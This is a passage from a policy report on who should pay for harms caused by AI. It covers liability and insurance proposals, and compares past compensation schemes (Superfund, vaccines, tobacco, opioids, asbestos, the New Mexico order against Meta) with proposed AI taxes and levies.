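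In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders liable for a company's unpaid injury claims in proportion to their holdings. After the start-up's $500 million disaster, its $20 million would leave $480 million unpaid, and an investor with 10 percent of the shares would owe $48 million. Investors would then have as much reason as the rest of society to want the start-up to take the $3 million precaution.

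But small shareholders can't inspect an AI model, and wealthy ones might sell risky shares to people with little to lose. A narrower rule could apply only to investors who control the company or appoint its directors. It would reach the people best able to demand precautions, but also make investors more reluctant to fund new developers, including careful ones.

### Developers insuring one another

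If outside insurers can't judge the risk, developers could insure each other through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose one for leading AI developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026). It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and poorly equipped for this work, and that most cases end in a settlement between lawyers, so experts never investigate what went wrong. All three are connected to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.

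Mutual insurance is an old model. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts how Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged brick construction and better firefighting. Shipowners have used mutuals to cover injury and pollution claims since the nineteenth century.

Like a flat premium, a mutual could easily give its members too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose five developers share all losses equally, and one of them can spend $3 million to cut expected harm by $5 million. That developer would save only $1 million, its fifth of the reduction, so it wouldn't spend the money. But the other four would save $4 million between them, so they would have good reason to require the precaution or to charge a careless member more. Without standards and incident reviews, the mutual would only divide losses among its members.

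A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes that if one developer caused a disaster it could not fully pay for, the law should make the others pay the rest. The author expects them to watch each other more closely as a result and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete. With the start-up's numbers, each of four other developers would face a possible bill of $120 million, and the precaution would cut each one's expected cost from $2.4 million to $1.2 million.

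Developers in a mutual would find it hard to monitor each other because they keep their models secret. Large members could also write standards that suited themselves and kept new companies out. A handful of companies can't spread risk widely, particularly if they train their models in similar ways and the same fault appears in all of them. Five developers with $20 million each couldn't pay for a $500 million harm, so a mutual needs rich members or outside money.

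### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when companies and insurers were unwilling to accept the risk of a major accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited that risk, and later amendments made the whole industry share it. Today the operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, with annual payments capped at about $25 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide how to cover anything further.

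The operators pay nothing into the shared layer until an accident happens, so the scheme doesn't tie up $15 billion. The scheme has never faced a very large claim. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which the first layer covered easily. The industry also founded an organization that year to inspect plants and share lessons, although fear of tighter regulation was probably as strong a motive as the shared liability.

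*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on this scheme to propose three layers of coverage for the most advanced AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. Stetler expects this structure to produce information about risk and limit the financial damage from a disaster.

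AI has far fewer companies than the nuclear industry to share the cost. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer. The government also licenses every reactor and knows where it is, but it would have more difficulty collecting a contribution from a foreign company that published an open-weight model.

A limit on liability also works as a subsidy. Suppose an industry's liability is capped at $16 billion and it has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Taxpayers or victims would bear the remaining $84 billion, an expected cost of $84 million a year that the industry has no reason to reduce. The government could charge that amount as a premium and vary it with each company's safety, but it would face the same pricing problem as private insurers.

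### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Some disasters would be too large for any company, insurer or perhaps government to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been an uninsurable catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took while it still had the money and courts still functioned.

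Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The same weakness has a 10 percent chance of causing a $50 million accident instead. A court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident to make the developer's expected punitive damages equal the expected harm from the catastrophe, because 10 percent of $10 billion is $1 billion.

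That is 200 times the victims' loss. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. An award of nine times the ordinary damages would be $450 million, and the developer's expected cost would be $45 million, less than 5 percent of the expected harm from the catastrophe. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would need a change in the law.

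A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and a tenfold error would turn a $10 billion award into $1 billion or $100 billion. Many developers couldn't pay even $1 billion, so Weil also supports compulsory insurance. His approach depends on dangerous models causing smaller accidents first. If a model's first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to make the developer pay for that risk.

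## How have other industries paid for harm already caused?

The United States has often had to find money for damage already done. Its schemes for toxic waste, vaccine injuries, smoking, opioid addiction and asbestos disease raised the money in different ways, with very different results. In 2026 a New Mexico judge drew on some of the same law in a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

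### Superfund and old pollution

In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, learned that they were living on a chemical dump. Congress responded in 1980 with the Superfund law, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up the worst toxic sites and bill the companies that produced the waste, some of those that transported it, or the current owner of the land. Liability is strict and retroactive, so a company can owe money for dumping that was legal at the time. Liability is also usually joint, so if ten companies contributed equally to a site that costs $50 million to clean up and six of them have since closed, the other four may have to pay $12.5 million each instead of $5 million.

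Congress created a trust fund for sites with no surviving company that can pay. The fund was financed mainly by taxes on crude oil and chemicals, and later by a tax on large companies' income. These taxes expired at the end of 1995, and by 2003 the fund had almost run out. General taxpayers then covered most of its costs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Superfund* (2015) that the number of sites where the EPA finished construction work each year fell by 84 percent between 1999 and 2013. Lost revenue was probably only part of the reason, since many of the remaining sites were larger and more complicated. Congress brought back the chemical tax in July 2022, at twice the old rates, and the oil tax in January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel.

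The Superfund clean-ups repaired some of the damage. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) compared babies born within two kilometres of a site with babies born slightly further away, before and after the clean-up, and found that it reduced birth defects by 20 to 25 percent. But *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (Greenstone and Gallagher, 2008) found little difference in house prices between areas around sites that qualified for an early clean-up and areas around sites that narrowly missed out. Buyers may not have known about the health benefits, or may have avoided the areas because of their reputation.

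The EPA estimates that responsible companies have paid for about 70 percent of Superfund clean-up work. They and their insurers also spent heavily arguing over who owed what. In *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), Acton and Dixon found that 88 percent of the money insurers spent on Superfund claims went to legal and related costs. For large industrial companies, the figure was 21 percent.

Billing a company for pollution it caused decades ago can make other companies more careful now. The best evidence comes from a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge parent companies for pollution by their subsidiaries. Akey and Appel (2021) found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries then rose by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control. The taxes don't encourage companies to handle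 their waste more carefully, because a careful oil company pays the same amount per barrel as a careless one.

### A small tax on every vaccine

In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress set up the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 to pay injured people without driving out the rest. Manufacturers fund it through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the tax on a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

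Under the vaccine injury programme, an injured person files a claim against the government and doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they should appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government can show another cause. Other claimants have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury.

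By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion to more than 12,000 people, an average of a little over $400,000 each. The government agency that helps run it estimates that about one person receives compensation for every million doses distributed. At that rate, compensation costs roughly 40 cents a dose, less than the tax brings in, and the fund has built up a surplus of more than $4 billion.

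The US vaccine injury programme has plenty of money, but it can still pay late and too little. Congress wanted a decision within 240 days, but the GAO reported in *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2014) that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. The 1986 law that created the programme allowed for only eight special masters, the officials who decide claims. It also capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 without adjusting for inflation, and prices have roughly tripled since then.

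The tax gives manufacturers no reason to make a vaccine safer, because it depends on how many diseases the vaccine prevents, not how many people it injures. The law also protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. Safety depends on regulators, who require trials before a vaccine goes on sale and monitor injuries afterwards. Without an equally strong regulator, a similar scheme for another industry would pay victims but do little to prevent future injuries.

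### Tobacco: money with few conditions

In 1998, 46 states settled their claims against the largest cigarette companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The amount depends partly on how many cigarettes they sell. They also accepted limits on advertising, including a ban on cartoon characters.

The states could spend their tobacco settlement money on almost anything. In *Meta settlement brings questions about where and how to use the money* (Hall, 2026), the health policy researcher Dennis Scanlon says some of it went to golf course sprinklers and subsidies for tobacco farmers. Cities and counties complained that they had received nothing, although the damage was in their communities. According to GAO testimony from 2007, states allocated only 3.5 percent of their 2000 to 2005 payments to tobacco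 control, compared with about 30 percent to health care and 23 percent to budget shortfalls.

States still spend little of their tobacco money on reducing smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculated in *Broken Promises to Our Children* (2024) that states would collect $25.9 billion that year from their settlement with tobacco companies and from tobacco taxes. They would spend $728.6 million of it, or 2.8 percent, on preventing smoking and helping people quit. That is less than a quarter of the $3.3 billion that federal health officials recommend.

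Even so, the settlement probably reduced smoking. Cigarette companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack within days of signing, so smokers paid much of the bill, and higher prices lead some people to smoke less or never start. The payments worked like a tax on cigarettes. They also gave the states a financial interest in the industry's survival, because states receive less money when people quit. Several states deepened this conflict of interest by borrowing against future payments.

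### Opioids: money with conditions

In the 2010s, states and more than 3,000 city, county and tribal governments sued the companies that made, distributed and sold opioid painkillers. Under the settlements, states could receive the full amount only if local governments dropped their own cases, so local officials could bargain for a share. In Pennsylvania, counties receive 70 percent of the money. Hall puts the national total at more than $50 billion.

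The largest agreement, with three distributors and Johnson & Johnson, requires states and local governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money on abatement, which means reducing a continuing harm to the public or paying others to do so. Here it includes addiction treatment and naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. People who became addicted receive little of this money directly, but they can benefit from the services it pays for.

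Requiring opioid money to be spent on abatement has worked better than setting no such condition, as happened with tobacco, but officials can interpret abatement broadly. Hall reports that governments spent $61 million of opioid money on law enforcement in 2024, including on cameras that read number plates. The spending can also be hard to trace. KFF Health News and its research partners examined more than $6 billion that governments received in 2022 and 2023. Officials had spent or committed about a third and set aside another third, but the rest could not be traced from public reports.

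It is unclear whether the opioid settlements deterred anyone. Doctors had been prescribing fewer opioids since 2012, long before most companies settled, and illegal fentanyl had become the main cause of overdose deaths. The settlements came too late to prevent the addictions that led people to fentanyl. The distributors did agree to share data on suspicious orders, which may stop huge numbers of pills from reaching a small town again.

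### Asbestos: when claims outlast the money

Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in. When the manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, many of its future claimants did not yet know they were ill. Its reorganisation created a trust, funded by the company and its insurers, to pay them later. Congress wrote this arrangement into bankruptcy law in 1994. People with new claims apply to the trust and can't sue the reorganised company. They must show that they were exposed to Johns-Manville's products and have a recognised disease, but they don't have to show that the company was careless.

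About 60 asbestos trusts had paid 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion by 2010, according to the GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011). But payments can be far below a claim's assessed value. The Manville trust values a typical case of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, at $350,000, but in recent years it has paid 5.1 percent of that, or $17,850. Many victims also collect from other trusts because they worked with several companies' products.

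Trustees pay so little partly because they have to guess how many people will fall ill. Suppose a trust has $1 billion and its trustees expect $4 billion in claims, so they pay 25 percent of each. After settling the first $3 billion in claims for $750 million, they discover that the total will be $8 billion. The remaining $250 million can cover only 5 percent of the other $5 billion. The Manville trust began by paying claims in full and was almost out of cash by 1990.

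Trusts at least avoid some of the expense of court. In *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), Carroll and colleagues at the research institute RAND estimated that only about 42 percent of the money companies and insurers had spent on asbestos lawsuits went to claimants, while the rest went to lawyers and other costs.

It is hard to measure how much the threat of paying compensation deterred asbestos use. American consumption peaked in 1973, the year of a landmark ruling for an injured worker, but workplace rules were also becoming stricter. Most of the exposure behind today's claims happened before the ruling or the rules could have much effect.

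A similar trust could help people who discover only after Character.AI's sale that its chatbots harmed them, but the 1994 law covers only asbestos. A court handling an AI company's bankruptcy could approve a fund for known victims. Its authority to protect a buyer from claims by people who have not yet come forward would be less clear.

### The clean-up order against Meta

Social media harms resemble AI harms more closely than harms from pollution or asbestos do, since both come from software that changes constantly and affects people in different ways. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico and ordered it to pay $567 million into an abatement fund. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026).

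New Mexico argued that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court might order to stop its emissions and repair existing damage but not to shut down. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

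Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case that had created such a fund. He relied on a California ruling against lead paint companies and a 2025 federal appeals ruling on opioids in West Virginia. Other courts have rejected this use of nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, and Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that state law barred public nuisance claims over the sale of opioids. Meta's appeal is therefore a serious test of whether nuisance law can support such a fund.

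*New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta* (Koch, 2026) reports that the state had asked for $953 million. Biedscheid reduced the amount because other social media companies shared the blame and because he thought the state's 15-year plan would treat harm that did not yet exist. He limited spending to five years and refused to fund new clinics or hospitals. Treatment gets $420 million, or 74 percent of the fund. Screening gets $90 million, awareness and prevention $33 million, referrals $15 million, and running and evaluating the programme $9 million.

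Nuisance law also spared the state from proving which teenagers social media had harmed, a requirement that would defeat many individual lawsuits. One expert estimated that 26 percent of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. That figure alone would not meet the more-likely-than-not standard in a teenager's own lawsuit. The state instead had to show that Meta was a substantial cause of harm across the population. Meta's experts said scientific studies had not established that social media causes such harm, but the judge thought they had taken too narrow a view of the evidence.

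The fund can pay only for continuing or highly probable harm, so people have to sue separately for compensation for what they have already suffered. In March, a Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman $6 million from Meta and Google's YouTube, and both companies said they would appeal. The abatement money is also separate from a $375 million penalty that a New Mexico jury imposed on Meta in March for misleading the public. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes that penalty as punishment for past misconduct and the fund as closer to paying for an environmental clean-up. In October, New Mexico won a further $25 billion penalty over Meta's handling of user data. Legal experts think Meta has a good chance of reducing it, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026).

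An appeal may delay the money. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Source NM that the appeal could take "months, if not years", and said he would ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime.

### What Meta agreed to pay other states

Three weeks after the New Mexico ruling, Meta agreed to a settlement that would pay 47 other states up to $17.1 billion over ten years. No court had decided that these states were entitled to abatement. They would receive about $12.2 billion, and the rest only if certain conditions were met, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General*. The law firm, which represents families, adds that the deal creates no compensation fund for them.

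Some states have more freedom to spend this money than they had with opioid money. Hall reports that Pennsylvania's attorney general can use the state's payments for "any lawful purpose", and that part of Alaska's share goes into its general budget. California's agreement reserves much of its share for preventing or repairing harm to young people, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). In states with few conditions, officials could spend the money on unrelated things, as happened with tobacco settlement money.

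More than 1,600 school districts have also filed complaints against social media companies. The first district due for trial, in Breathitt County, Kentucky, settled in May. Boninger (2026), in *Taken for a Googley Ride*, criticises its agreement with Google because it entrenches Google's products in the district's schools and releases the company from responsibility for future harm. A settlement like this can look like repair while helping the company keep its customers.

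The payments are small for a company of Meta's size. Its two New Mexico payments from the spring and summer came to $942 million, and investors seemed unconcerned, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta's 2025 profit was about $60 billion, so it earned $942 million in less than six days on average. The larger settlement, at $1.7 billion a year, is under 1 percent of the $201 billion in 2025 revenue that Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

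The lawsuits still seem to have changed Meta's behaviour. Biedscheid noted that the company had significantly improved its protections for teenagers during the case. In the larger settlement, Meta agreed to a two-hour daily limit and an overnight block for users under 18, both of which probably cost it some advertising revenue.

### The schemes compared

The table compares the five older schemes with the New Mexico order. The last column is a judgement, because few researchers have been able to separate the effect of paying from the effect of regulation.

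| Scheme | Who paid | What triggers payment | Did the money reach repair or victims? | Did it deter later harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund | Polluters and landowners, oil and chemical taxes, taxpayers | Dangerous contamination at a site | Mostly repair, after long delays and high legal costs | Yes, through liability, but not through the taxes |
| Vaccine programme | Manufacturers, through a tax on each dose | A listed injury, or proof that the vaccine caused it | Victims, often after several years | Little, because regulators do this work |
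| Tobacco settlement | Cigarette companies and, through prices, smokers | A settlement, then yearly cigarette sales | Very little went to tobacco control | Probably, by raising prices |
| Opioid settlements | Manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies | Settlements with states and local governments | Mostly reserved for abatement, but hard to trace | Unclear, because prescribing was already falling |
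| Asbestos trusts | Bankrupt companies and their insurers | Exposure and a recognised disease | Victims, often at a small fraction of their claim's value | Unclear, and too late for most exposure |
| New Mexico fund | Meta, if the order survives appeal | A court's finding of public nuisance | Reserved for treatment and prevention | Some, though perhaps more through the lawsuit than the payment |

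Superfund and the vaccine programme have the best record of getting money to its intended purpose, and both began with a law that set out what the money was for. The states that received tobacco settlement money decided how to use it after it arrived. Setting a clear purpose did not ensure that a scheme would deter harm, since a company's own conduct affected its Superfund liability but not the taxes that funded Superfund and the vaccine programme.

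### Where AI is different

All five schemes could link a harm to a product or an industry. Scientists can identify the chemicals in a polluted stream, and a medical record usually shows which vaccine a patient received. Asbestos fibres don't carry a brand name, but trusts can check where a claimant worked and which products were used there. But a fake image or misleading article may show no sign of which model made it, and only a hosted service is likely to have a record of making it.

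The vaccine programme presumes causation for injuries on a list. The same approach could work for fake intimate images, because the image itself is the harm and a victim would need to show only that it depicts her and is AI-made. It would work badly for depression after months of conversations with a chatbot, since depression is common and has many causes. New Mexico dealt with this problem by using population-wide statistics, for which it had school surveys covering more than a decade of social media use. Nobody has comparable data for chatbots yet.

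AI harms may also have far more contributors. The tobacco settlement could cover most of the cigarette market by starting with four companies, but thousands of people have published adapters for making deepfakes, often under false names. Suppose removing a set of images costs $100 million, five developers contributed equally, and a court can reach only two of them. Under Superfund's rule of joint liability, the court would charge each of the two $50 million and raise the whole sum. If it instead charged each developer only its own share, as Biedscheid did for Meta, each would pay $20 million, leaving $60 million of the work unfunded. Joint liability would fund more of the repair, but developers would pay for harm they could not have prevented.

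The larger Meta settlement uses incentives to bring in other contributors. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the daily limit on each platform will fall to 60 minutes and last for ten years instead of five, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Acting Alaska Attorney General Cori Mills Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement* (2026). Pennsylvania will also receive its full payment only if other companies join, so its officials have a financial reason to pursue them. This approach can work with a few large companies that have offices and lawyers, but not with anonymous publishers.

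AI products also change faster than courts can act. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and won its abatement order 32 months later. In that time, OpenAI launched GPT-4o and removed it from ordinary use in ChatGPT. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) argues that comparing platforms with tobacco fails because a platform's algorithms keep changing. A ban on cigarette billboards stays useful for decades because cigarettes hardly change, but a rule about one feature of a chatbot may soon be out of date.

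Biedscheid's order already covers some AI. It requires Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots, and to stop adults from using them to simulate such conversations with children. He based these rules on the harm rather than on a particular model, so they should still apply when Meta replaces the software. However, they last for five years and cover only users in New Mexico, and PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the company has no deadline for introducing the safeguards.

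National borders cause more difficulty than state ones. Polluted land stays where it is, and a manufacturer has to pay the vaccine tax to sell in the United States, but software can reach Americans from anywhere. Biedscheid declined to order the strictest age checks partly because he had authority over only one company, and young people could move to its competitors. Someone who wants to make a deepfake can likewise switch from an American service to an open-weight model published abroad. A fund financed by American companies could pay to remove the resulting images, but the publisher of that model would contribute nothing.

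## Could a tax or levy on AI fund repair and compensation?

A government can tax a whole industry without anyone having to prove in court which company caused which injury. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a fee on data centres' water use to public ownership of AI companies. How much any of them would help people harmed by AI depends on what the government charges for and where the money goes.

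### Pricing harm and raising money

A corrective tax charges a company for the harm it causes, so the company has to count that harm as a cost. A levy, like the 1 percent charge on image tools in the earlier example, mainly raises money.

Suppose an AI service edits 100 million photographs of real people a year. One edit in a hundred harms the person shown, at an average cost of $10, so the service does $10 million of harm. A tax of 10 cents on every edit would raise $10 million and discourage edits that users barely value. But it would give the company almost no reason to buy a filter that blocks 90 percent of the harmful images, because the filter would cut its tax bill by only $90,000.

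A tax of $10 on each harmful image would also raise $10 million at first, but the filter would now save the company $9 million in tax. If the filter cost $2 million, the company would buy it, and the tax would then raise only $1 million. The tax would prevent most new harmful images, but it would be a poor source of money for removing existing ones.

A tax on harmful images is also harder to run, because somebody has to count them. An inspector who checked a random sample of 10,000 edits would expect to find about 100 harmful ones but could find 80 or 120 by chance, so the company's bill could be wrong by a fifth. Reviewers also disagree about which images are harmful, as they did in the study of Grok's later conversations.

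### Matching the tax to the harm

A tax base is what the government taxes, such as sales or electricity. Faivre and Cen argue that the closer the base is to the harmful activity, the better a tax can discourage it. A tax on revenue or profits changes behaviour less but is better suited to redistributing money or paying for oversight.

Electricity is the easiest tax base to measure, because utilities already meter it. The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A tax on each kilowatt-hour would encourage AI companies to use less power, while a tax on the capacity they reserve would encourage them to predict their needs accurately. Accurate predictions matter because utilities can pass the cost of unused capacity on to other customers. Ohio addressed this with a pricing rule that makes large data centres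 pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less.

An electricity tax does little about harm from what AI produces, because an image generator can use as much electricity to draw a landscape as to make a fake nude. It is also hard to separate the electricity used for AI from that used for a data centre's other work.

A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would rise with use, so it suits harms that also grow with use, such as lost jobs. An employer who replaces a worker with AI stops paying payroll tax on that worker's wages, and a token tax could offset some of that saving. However, the tax would be the same for AI that helps a nurse as for AI that replaces one. It would not tax the training of new models, and if it covered only purchased services, large companies might avoid it by running their own models.

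Faivre and Cen suggest giving tax credits to companies that pay the people whose creative work they use. A credit based on the total amount paid would encourage a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of creators paid would encourage many small payments.

| Tax base | What it suits best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Harms that nobody can trace to one company | Whether the company is careful |
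| Tokens | Harms that grow with use, such as lost work | Training, and whether the use is helpful |
| Electricity and water | Higher bills and shortages near data centres | What the AI produces |
| Unusually high profits | Widespread risks from the largest models | Harm by companies that lose money |
| Shares | Wealth concentrated among a few owners | Any particular harm |

A tax on profits would have raised nothing from Character.AI, which was losing millions of dollars a month before it went bankrupt. Faivre and Cen also think governments may be wrong to tax some harms at all. Taxing discrimination or lost privacy could suggest that some amount is acceptable as long as the company pays.

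### Who ends up paying

Suppose a pharmacy chain pays a developer $1 million a year for an AI model, and the government introduces a 3 percent tax on the developer's revenue. If the developer raises its price by $20,000, the pharmacy bears about two-thirds of the tax. The split depends largely on how easily the pharmacy could switch to another product or do without one.

A higher price can be useful under a corrective tax because it discourages the harmful activity, but under a levy it mainly affects who pays for the repair. A careful pharmacy that buys AI may pay for damage somebody else did. Even so, charging people who chose to buy AI is fairer than leaving the whole cost with strangers it harmed.

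Companies may also move to avoid a tax. A developer can train a model in another state or country, so a tax on data centres or local profits is easier to avoid than one on sales to local customers. If a data centre moves across a state border, it may raise electricity bills in the new state instead. A tax on sales also applies to foreign companies, but it raises nothing from someone who gives away an open-weight model.

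If only "AI companies" owe the tax, a company can also avoid it by splitting itself up or describing its products as ordinary software. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing any company that advertises an AI product as an AI company. This would also discourage companies from exaggerating how much AI they use.

### When payment looks like permission

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports that late pick-ups roughly doubled when some day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have seen the fine as payment for a service.

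Faivre and Cen worry that AI companies could treat a tax in the same way, especially where no payment can undo the harm. The comparison isn't exact, because a company that thinks only about profit has less guilt to lose than a parent. In economic theory, paying the tax and carrying on is also fine if the tax covers all the harm and the activity is worth more than the harm it causes. But few AI taxes could be matched to the harm that accurately, and a levy isn't designed to be.

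A government can reduce this risk by keeping its other rules in place, though one leading proposal would do nearly the opposite. It could tax image generators and still make it illegal to create sexual images of people without their consent. The law could also state that paying the tax is no defence in a lawsuit.

### Four proposals

Three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August 2026, according to MLex's *US House Democrats introduce bill to tax AI companies, offset layoffs* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that major AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever was greater. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent. The token tax would raise more only if a company's tokens were worth more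 than 1.5 times its AI revenue, which might happen if it gave much of its service away.

Casar argues that a token tax should also take account of computing power, so that companies can't avoid it by changing how they count tokens. He adds that the tax would raise money even if employers cut jobs before AI companies made a profit. The money would help create jobs in housing construction, care for children and older people, and other areas. Workers wouldn't have to prove that AI took their jobs, but a recession that AI didn't cause would also increase the tax.

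Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the AI industry. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of the company. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion, cutting an investor's 10 percent stake to 5 percent. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value on payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing. For a $1 trillion fund, that would be $50 billion, or roughly $150 a person.

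The Sanders bill would take the same share of stock from careful and careless companies. It could still affect safety, because a public commission would vote the government's shares and choose board members, who could put public safety ahead of profit. But the government would also have a stake in the companies' success. If a court ordered one of them to pay $1 billion to people it had harmed, the public fund would bear about half the loss.

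Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill for an AI Horizon Fund on 24 September 2026. It would tax the largest technology companies on AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). Kelly's earlier plan for the fund also included improving energy and water systems. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* objects that AI companies already pay taxes like any other business, and that regulating electricity prices better would be a more direct way to pay for the grid.

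Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has proposed that companies selling or running AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, pay a levy of 1 to 1.5 percent of their European AI revenue. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would support new content and the cultural sector, but would not pay individual creators for the use of their work. In return, developers would be protected from liability for training on material available online. The levy would therefore be a payment for permission, and Mistral, as a developer, would benefit from it.

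A company with $10 billion of European AI revenue would pay $100 million to $150 million a year under Mensch's plan. Anthropic agreed to pay authors roughly $3,000 a work over pirated books. At that rate, $150 million would cover 50,000 works. The European Parliament has called for fair payment to rights holders and opposes letting developers train on everything in exchange for a flat fee.

| Proposal | What it charges | Who pays, and when | Use of the money | Status in early December 2026 |
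|---|---|---|---|---|
| House token tax | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | Major AI companies, at higher rates when unemployment passes 5% | Job creation | Bill, not enacted |
| Sanders's wealth fund | New shares, until the government holds half | Companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | Payments and services for all Americans | Bill, not enacted |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | AI and digital advertising | The largest technology companies | Worker programmes and unemployment benefits | Bill, not enacted |
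| Mistral's levy | 1 to 1.5% of European AI revenue | Companies selling or running AI models in Europe | Culture and new content | A company's proposal |

Kelly's fund comes closest to paying for harm that has already happened, because it would support people who have lost their jobs. The House bill would also help unemployed people, whatever the cause. Sanders's fund would mainly redistribute the gains from AI. Mistral's levy would support an industry that AI may damage, but it would not compensate the people in it. None of the four is designed to pay for removing fake images, securing breached systems or compensating people injured by a chatbot's advice.

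The U.S. House of Representatives referred the token-tax bill to two committees. All three American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can sometimes pass tax bills by a simple majority, which is an advantage over most other AI legislation. Some states are moving faster. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use.

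### What a 1 percent levy could pay for

A levy of 1 percent on a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $500 million a year. The displaced worker in the earlier example had an income of $50,000 that fell by 25 percent, a loss of $12,500 a year. The levy could replace that lost income for 40,000 workers at a time, which would be only a small share of the workers affected by a large loss of jobs.

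The American labour force has about 170 million people. If AI put 0.1 percent of them, or 170,000 people, in the same position, replacing their lost income would cost $2.1 billion a year. To cover that, the company would need to pay 4.25 percent of its revenue, or the government would have to collect the 1 percent levy from several companies of that size.

The same levy could do much more about fake images. Suppose it costs $100 to find an image, report it and press for its removal. Doing this for all 1.8 million images that the New York Times estimated Grok had produced would cost $180 million, a little over a third of one year's levy. If removal succeeded as often as it does for Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, about 108,000 images would still be online.

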